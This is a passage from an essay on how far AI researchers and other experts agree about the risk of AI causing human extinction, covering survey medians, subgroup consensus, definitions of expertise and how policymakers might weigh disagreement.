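AI Impacts hasn't reported how many researchers think the worst outcome is more likely than not. But only one in ten gave it a chance of 25% or more, so the share is at most about 10%. A modest difference in response rates could have produced the 58% majority.

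No opinion about AI in the table comes close to the agreement about climate change. That comparison is slightly unfair to AI researchers, because climate scientists were judging the cause of something that has already happened, and experts on almost any subject would agree less when predicting what will happen by the end of the century.

### Consensus within a subgroup

A minority opinion can still be a consensus within a smaller group. All 59 people whose answers were published from the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 5% or more. The question covered every cause, not just AI.

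This is a consensus among the respondents at that summit, but calling it a consensus of experts is misleading. Any opinion is unanimous among the people who hold it, and a meeting of people who want AI built as fast as possible could agree just as strongly that the danger is small. Outsiders can learn something about the danger from a consensus only if the group is defined without reference to the opinion, for example by what its members have published or which exams they have passed.

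A large majority can also agree that a minority's fear deserves study. Very few AI researchers think that AI will probably destroy humanity, but 70% want society to prioritize safety research more. Someone can hold both views, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down.

Agreement might be even wider if someone asked the researchers Resnick's question. Only 8% wanted safety research to have less priority, and about 22% wanted its priority to stay about the same. If most of that 22% would accept a higher priority, around nine in ten researchers would either want it or tolerate it. Nobody seems to have asked them, and they might object if the money had to come from their own projects.

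Opinion about jobs has a similar pattern. Economists are much less sure than the public that jobs will disappear, but large majorities of both groups support retraining for displaced workers.

### Is the median a consensus?

Financial analysts often call the average of many forecasts the "consensus estimate". In that sense, AI researchers do have a consensus that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction or something as bad.

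A median doesn't show that people agree, because every set of numbers has one. If 49 researchers put the chance of extinction at zero, two put it at 5% and 49 put it at 90%, the median is 5%, though 98 of the 100 disagree with it. The real answers are less polarised, but at least a quarter of the researchers gave 19% or more, and the median doubled to 10% when the question named loss of human control as the cause.

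The median may still be a good estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Miller also describes Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon's argument that combining separate judgements draws out a group's knowledge better than discussion, which can push members towards extremes. This gives a government a reason to use the 5% figure, but it doesn't show that researchers agree on it, since combining forecasts is most useful when people have different information and therefore give different answers.

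The share of researchers whose answers lie close to the median, say between 2.5% and 10%, would be a more direct measure of agreement. Anyone could calculate it from the anonymised 2023 answers, which AI Impacts has published. "Consensus estimate" would be a fair name if nine in ten answers fell in that range, but the known spread already shows that fewer do.

### Who counts as an expert

In climate science, the definition of an expert matters less than one might expect because, as *Consensus on consensus* argues, agreement about human-caused warming rises with expertise in the field. The economist Richard Tol got a different result from Cook's, and the paper replies that he had used surveys of non-experts, such as economic geologists.

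Whether the most expert AI researchers are more worried than their peers depends on how expertise is measured. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, those with 20 or more years in their field were less worried than the rest, while those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines were more worried.

There is a good case for asking AI researchers anyway, because whether people can keep control of a very capable AI system is partly a technical question, and no other profession knows more about how these systems work and fail. Experts also predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, though both groups underestimated it.

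The case against treating AI researchers as experts on extinction risk is that building a technology is different from forecasting its effects. Most AI researchers work on narrow problems, such as making a model faster or more accurate. The chance of extinction also depends on how governments would react to smaller disasters, how easily a disease can be engineered and how hard it would be to kill people in remote places. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of any of these.

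Other groups have limitations too. National security practitioners know about threats, but few of them ranked AI's power of inference as a major one. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a lack of technical expertise may help explain this. Superforecasters may know little about AI, and many AI safety researchers chose the job because they were already worried.

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports on 272 AI experts from industry, academia, government and the community, and concludes that AI is a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. This range of backgrounds is closer to what Miller asks for, but the university describes the participants as experts on AI risk, so they too may have been worried to begin with. It was also a Delphi study, in which participants usually see a summary of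 the group's answers and then answer again. This lets them learn from each other but also encourages them to converge, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered separately.

Dividing the question among several groups would make more sense than giving all of it to one. AI researchers could estimate whether systems that resist human control will exist, biologists and military specialists whether such a system could kill nearly everyone, and people who study governments whether anyone would stop it in time. If their answers were 50%, 20% and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it, the chance of extinction by this route would be 5% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). The method has its own bias, because it covers only the routes that somebody has thought of. But it would show where people disagree, and each group would answer a question it knows something about.

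Expertise on job loss is divided in the same way. AI specialists can better judge which tasks machines will be able to do, while economists can better judge how employers and displaced workers would respond. On employment in 2030, economists disagree far more about the economy than about the speed of AI progress, so a survey of only AI researchers would miss most of the dispute.

### Whether disagreement is a reason to dismiss the risk

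The physician Galen observed that mathematicians could agree and philosophers could not, and concluded that philosophers had no knowledge. On that view, experts whose estimates range from zero to 99% don't know the chance of extinction, and governments should spend money on dangers that are better understood. People who warn of disaster when most of their field disagrees are also usually wrong. Miller remarks that for every Galileo there are hundreds of forgotten, misguided contrarians. Acting on all their warnings would be very expensive, and in the case of AI it could delay medicines and slow economic growth.

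In Scientific American's article on climate change, Cook says that members of the public who think scientists disagree reason the same way, and conclude that they might as well wait until the scientists work it out. Waiting is sensible when a mistake can be corrected later, but much less so when the risk is extinction, because the evidence that would settle the argument might be the disaster itself. And if researchers can't agree that AI is dangerous, they haven't agreed that it is safe either.

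Disagreement doesn't reduce the probability to zero either. At the end of the 2023 exchange, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the median worried participant put it at 20%. A minister who gave the sceptics nine times as much weight as the worried side would estimate about 2.1% (0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%). To get below 1%, she would have to give the worried side less than about 4.5% of the weight, and so be very confident that they are mistaken.

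The flaw in this calculation is that it lets any small group influence policy by naming a high enough number. If a minister gives 1% of the weight to a sect that is certain the world will end, the calculated risk is at least 1%, whatever everyone else believes. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a minority deserves any weight, and that judgment can't be based on the size of the minority's estimate.

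Resnick's approach is useful here because it depends on whether anyone has answered the minority's argument. The worried experts do better than the sect on this test. The sceptics in the 2023 exchange understood the worried experts' case, argued with them for eight weeks and still didn't refute it. Most AI researchers want more work on safety, which suggests that they don't regard the fear as foolish.

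This argument strongly supports funding research and taking modest precautions while experts disagree, but it gives weaker support to measures as drastic as a long ban on advanced AI. Whether such a ban is worthwhile depends much more on whether the true risk is nearer 0.12% or 20%, and experts disagree most about that.
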